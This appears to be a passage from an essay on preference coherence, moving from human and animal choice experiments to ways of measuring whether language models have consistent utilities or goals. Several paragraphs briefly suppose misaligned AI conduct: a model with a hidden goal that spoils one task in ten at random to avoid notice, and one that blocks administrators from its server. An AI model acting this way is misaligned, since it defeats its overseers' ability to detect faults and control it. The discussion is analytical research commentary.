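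Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened. They used Tversky's gambles with larger prizes, a second set of money gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two broke the rule significantly, both from the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect two or three by chance. The test was sensitive enough to detect most violations in simulations, where it detected 76.6% of choosers who broke the rule. However, that figure is an average over violations picked at random, and the test may be worse at detecting the particular pattern Tversky was looking for.

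Even this more generous model assumes that, although the ranking may change from one choice to the next, the change doesn't depend on which pair the experimenter offers. Suppose the student asked his professor about the alumni centre and the library only on Mondays, the library and the café only on Wednesdays, and the café and the alumni centre only on Fridays. She would choose the first of each pair every time, so her choices would form a circle and break the rule as badly as possible. Regenwetter and colleagues guarded against this by mixing the pairs at random and putting other gambles between them.

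Their result shows only that changing tastes explain nearly all the data equally well, not that Tversky's students had transitive preferences. But if the student who described his method really followed it, his preferences were circular at every moment, and no change of taste is needed to explain them.

### Hungry birds

Hunger can make an animal look inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives a human example. A woman prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences aren't intransitive, because she was hungry only when she made the first choice. We can explain the choices to a person and ask for all of them at once, but an animal has to learn what each option offers by trying it, and it may eat different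 amounts while it learns.

Their experiment tested regularity, a condition related to transitivity, under which adding an option to a menu should never make an animal choose one of the old options more often. Starlings chose between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short one. Some trials included a third option, a decoy that gave less food for the waiting time than either of the others. The experiment used two decoys, and the birds ate more while training with one than with the other.

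The researchers did not correct this difference in food for six birds. These birds seemed to violate regularity, because they chose the small, quick meal more often when one decoy was available than they had when no decoy was available after training with the other. Another six birds received extra food to make up the difference and showed no violations. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the decoys and varied only the amount of extra food. Birds that had eaten less preferred the large meal more strongly, the same shift that the decoys had seemed to cause.

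The groups were small, and the violation of regularity was only just significant (p = 0.049). But the researchers tested whether the birds' state explained the effect. They produced it by changing the birds' state and removed it by keeping their state the same. The violation refuted the assumption that a meal is worth the same to a bird however much it has already eaten.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspect that hunger also explains an earlier result with grey jays, which took greater risks for three raisins after one kind of training than after another. The bolder jays had collected about 25 raisins during training, and the more cautious ones about 62. Nobody had controlled for this difference, so their explanation is only a plausible guess, and they don't claim that an animal's state accounts for every reported inconsistency.

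Some inconsistencies persist in animals with long experience of the options. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices between gambles designed to test the independence axiom. They rarely reversed a preference, but the strength of their preferences often shifted in ways that violate the axiom, about as much as people's do. We could reconcile these choices with the axiom by supposing that the monkeys were disappointed at missing a sure reward, but we would need evidence that they were.

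Even an animal with a very simple nervous system can pass a test of consistent choice. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered worms, which have 302 neurons, two kinds of bacteria in varying proportions and measured how much of each they ate. The worms' choices satisfied GARP, and a utility function that economists often use for human shoppers fitted them well. The worms seem to choose consistently by bending their heads further towards the side where an attractive smell is getting stronger. Katzen and colleagues point out that this kind of consistency doesn't require reasoning or show that any took place.

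### Which assumption should we give up?

Economists and psychologists can fairly reply that every scientific test depends on extra assumptions. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't following the orbit Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet but never found one, because the fault this time was in Newton's theory. An unknown planet could always have explained a failure, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws were empty.

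The comparison works when we can check the assumption separately, as astronomers did by pointing a telescope at the place where Neptune should be. The researchers who fed the starlings made a similar check. We could look at the professor's timetable, or ask the shopper whether she made marmalade on Monday. If she did, we can't learn anything about her coherence from her two purchases. If she wanted the fruit for the same purpose both times, had nowhere else to be and regrets the wasted dollar, it is hard to attribute the inconsistency to anything but her choices.

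These checks all use information from outside the choices, as Sen said any judgement of consistency must. Some assumptions are easier to check than others. An experimenter can weigh a bird's food, but she can't inspect a person's preference for blue points in round seven. She dismisses that possibility because people don't have preferences like that, and she knows enough about people that she is probably right.

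Researchers sometimes use inconsistent choices to find faults in the test rather than in the subject. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) describes how to rank several options by combining choices between pairs. It notes that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce but can arise when one test mixes different motives. For example, an animal might choose between two foods because it is hungry, and between a food and a toy because it is bored. The paper recommends reporting the proportion of intransitive triplets as a measure of how far to trust the ranking.

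## What is measured when a language model is called coherent?

Researchers use "coherent" for at least three properties of language models. Some mean that a model's stated preferences fit a utility function, others that it errs in the same way every time, and others that its behaviour is easy to predict from a goal. A program that answered "A" to every question would score perfectly on some tests of these properties and very badly on others.

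Models are better subjects than starlings or shoppers in one respect because they can return to the same state before each choice, which Ngo thought no agent in the world could do. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it, and an experimenter can start a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. But each conversation then contains only one choice, so any inconsistency is between separate runs of the same weights. Models also usually generate words partly at random, so even identical questions can get different answers.

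### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and counted how often the models chose each outcome.

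They then fitted utilities that allow for some randomness. Each outcome x has a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility 1 higher than a kayak, and both variances are 0.5. The model should then choose the horse with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. The better the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the model's preferences are by this measure.

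More capable models scored higher. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

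These results could have come out differently, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and assumed that a kayak is the same outcome whatever the alternative is. They also assumed that swapping the options leaves the question unchanged. The second assumption matters because some models tend to answer with the same letter in either order. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. If the order were part of the question, these would be two unrelated choices. Mazeika and colleagues average the two answers, which gives each option 50%, and conclude that the model is indifferent. They note in support that it chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

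However, under Thornley's test, a model is indifferent between two options only if a small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,001, and again at $3,500, its preferences would be incomplete, like those of the woman who couldn't choose between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. Treating its answers as ties would hide this.

### What happens when "no preference" is an option?

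The most widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives from the 11 countries in that analysis. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but when a five-point scale included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

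An indifferent agent may choose either option when forced to pick, so these neutral answers don't prove the model is incoherent. But an agent that values all lives equally should prefer saving two Americans to saving one Japanese person, while the exchange rate of ten to one implies the opposite. The neutral answers therefore conflict with the exchange rate, unless the model gives them only because its developers trained it to sound impartial. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right. It does show that a reasonable change in format can reverse a conclusion about what a model values.

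In tests of five models, reversing the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asking the model to answer with a number instead of words, often shifted its answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the model to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed its ratings significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

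Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem by translating their questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it remained highly correlated throughout. The choice of questions may partly explain the disagreement. Items on a list that contains both kayaks and asteroids differ so much in value that a small difference in wording will rarely change the overall ranking. Opinions about work and society are closer together, so the same difference in wording can matter more.

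### Making one option better

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may still fail on new ones. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the earlier list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Versions of a statement about a medical treatment, for example, might range from slight relief to a complete cure. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 other statements. A model that prefers the treatment to some alternative should still prefer the treatment when it is more effective.

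Each of these "ladders" gives seven win rates against each alternative, and a model passes a test if the rate never falls as the statement improves. The 100 ladders give 3,000 tests per model. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
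| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest did worse than the middle-sized one. This is some evidence that preferences don't automatically become more coherent as models grow, although it comes from one model family and the earlier trend covered a much wider range of abilities.

The test is so strict that win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75 and 90% fail, even though the only drop, from 50% to 45%, could be due to a single answer out of 20. The researchers used the setting that makes answers least random, and added measures of the overall trend to distinguish small dips from larger failures. But a program that always answers "A" passes all 3,000 tests, because swapping the options gives it a 50% win rate at every step, so its win rate never falls.

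A failure also counts as incoherence only if the model agrees about which statements are better. If a model consistently preferred the weaker treatment, a falling win rate would follow from its preferences. Another model wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and a third model checked the order. Ajayi and colleagues dropped the 46 of 146 ladders that failed their checks, and separately asked each tested model to choose between steps of the same ladder.

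Sometimes the preferences being tested are supposed to be a person's rather than the model's. Software that acts for people may use a model to estimate how much a particular person would pay for something. If the model estimates $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $20 to exchange the cheaper item for the more expensive one. A model that estimated $5 for the exchange would fail, even though it ranked the items correctly. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested relations like this and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they spend, which is reasonable for small purchases but not for large ones such as houses.

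### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's stated preferences influence how it behaves in other tasks. They fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and these predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-back choices. They then told each model that it was in a competition to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's ranking.

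Other models judged 8,400 pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. Excluding ties, they chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Offering a preferred outcome also didn't lead to better work than offering no outcome.

These models were not doing their best by default. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for a strong performance, the text written after the plea won 76.8% of the time. So the models were unlike a maximiser that doesn't mind effort, which would always do its best and from which we might expect no difference. Disbelief in the sponsor is a less plausible reason for the models to have ignored it, because naming a harmful cause lowered the quality of their texts. Texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no stated cause.

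The models had consistent preferences when they answered questions about preferences, but those preferences didn't motivate their writing. This is a contradiction only if the same agent answers the questions and does the writing. The 60% result in *Utility Engineering* doesn't establish that, because naming a painting to save is only answering a question.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

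In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He asked four people to list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each thing's behaviour could be explained as maximising a single fixed utility function. Within each category, things ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

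The survey measured the opinions of 11 people, and critics doubted that the raters were judging the right property. Sohl-Dickstein's picture put a thermostat among the most coherent things. But a thermostat only seems to pursue a goal in the narrow conditions it was built for. If somebody leaves a window open, it keeps heating the room and does nothing about the window, and an oak tree in a box won't pull a lever to get water. The raters may have given high marks to anything with simple behaviour. Intelligent things also act in more varied situations, which gives them more opportunities to look inconsistent. As for the list of institutions, one that is neither clever nor coherent is unlikely to become well known, so cleverness and coherence could seem opposed among famous institutions even if they were unrelated in general.

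Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the total variance over all tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely unpredictable.

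We can work this out for a question with two possible answers, using squared differences (one of several versions in the paper). Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and suppose the model is wrong a fraction q of the time. A wrong answer has a squared difference of 1 + 1 = 2, so the average error is 2q. The average answer is (1 − q, q), which gives a squared bias of q² + q² = 2q². The variance is what remains, 2q − 2q² = 2q(1 − q), so

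error-incoherence = 2q(1 − q) / 2q = 1 − q.

A model that is wrong 10% of the time on every question therefore scores 0.9, while a model that always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong has the same accuracy but scores 0. A program that always answered "A" would also score 0. Very simple behaviour can therefore count as perfectly coherent on this measure, as it can in the survey.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected about 30 attempts at each task. Errors were more inconsistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer than usual attempts at the same task also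 had more inconsistent errors, with little difference in accuracy.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. They conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

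That conclusion depends on measuring errors against the right target. Suppose a model had a hidden goal of slowing a project down, and spoiled one task in ten at random to avoid being noticed. Its errors on individual tasks would have high variance, but it would look very consistent if we measured the delay to the whole project. The paper acknowledges a related limitation, which is that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, bias could come to dominate as the model gets better at pursuing it.

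The measurement also depends on what counts as the same answer. For software repairs, two programs count as the same if they pass the same tests, even if they work differently. For open questions about safety, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were, so two refusals with different reasons count as somewhat different answers. If we recorded only whether the model refused, some of that variance would disappear.

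### Predicting a model from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores an agent by how much a supposed goal helps us predict its behaviour. The mouse that always went to the cheese scored one bit per choice, and a mouse that goes there only 80% of the time would score about 0.28 bits.

To apply this to a language model, we have to decide what its goal might be about. If we choose the text it writes, then by Shah's construction any model that always gives the same reply to the same input gets the highest possible score, and the paper says such a measurement would not be very insightful. We could instead choose something the text affects, such as whether a piece of software works. But, as with the mouse, a low score would not rule out some other goal. The score also depends on the situations the model encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first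 moves differ and lead them to different places.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They consider a model that seems to be blocking administrators' access to the server it runs on. Its goal might be to keep everybody out, to keep out one person, or to keep people out only until it has finished a task. We could test some of these possibilities by changing the circumstances, but we can always describe a goal in more detail. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A good fit is still useful if it helps us predict what the system will do when somebody asks for access.

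Another approach gives the model a goal and checks whether it makes full use of its abilities to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses small tasks to estimate what a model can do, then combines them into a larger one. If a model's abilities should let it succeed 90% of the time but it succeeds only 60% of the time, it isn't fully directed at the goal. Most of the models tested weren't. This method distinguishes failing to use an ability from lacking it, but only for the goal the experimenter has set, so a model pursuing a different goal would be measured as only partly goal-directed.

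Examining a model's internal states may help with Ngo's problem that strange enough beliefs can justify any action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way to a target on a grid. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, and used separate programs to decode its internal representation of where it and the target were. The decoded map was rough, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A wrong turn could therefore be a sensible move by a model that is mistaken about its location. The researchers could check this only because they already knew what the model was trying to reach.

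### Weights, characters and single runs

The tests also differ in what counts as the same question and in whose coherence they measure. These differences greatly affect the results for a program that always answers "A".

| Test | Same question | Agent | Verdict on always answering "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted utilities | Same two outcomes, in either order | One set of weights, over many conversations | Indifferent to everything |
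| Ladders | Same two statements, in either order | One set of weights, with reasoning on or off | Passes every time |
| Error-incoherence | Same task, though the examples shown first may vary | All the runs of one model | No incoherence |
| Predictability from a goal | Same observations | One policy | Highest score for its own answers, zero for anything they can't affect |

The weights may not be the right choice of agent, because the same weights can play many characters. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each one. The correlation between utilities was 0.98 for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. If we pooled the model's answers as Sanders and Trump, we would find many contradictions, as we did when we treated the couple fighting over a thermostat as a single agent. A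 model that answers as itself may also be playing a character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. We would then learn about the assistant from its utilities, but perhaps little about what the same weights would do in another role.

We could also combine several runs into one agent. In the two-answer example, a model that is wrong 10% of the time has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18. If we average the answers of nine independent runs, the bias stays the same but the variance falls to 0.18/9 = 0.02, so the error-incoherence drops from 0.9 to 0.5. With 32 runs it is about 0.22. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. They note that actions in the world, such as sending an email, often can't be repeated and averaged.

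Some people who expect capable AI to be coherent are thinking of a single long run. They argue that tasks require coherence, because anything that spends weeks on a complicated project has to keep its actions aimed at the same result. This could be true of each run even if the same weights behave differently from one run to the next. The finding that longer runs have less consistent errors doesn't refute their argument, because the researchers compared runs with each other. Ten runs might each persistently pursue a different wrong goal. Their errors would have high variance, but any one of them could still do what people fear from a coherent agent.
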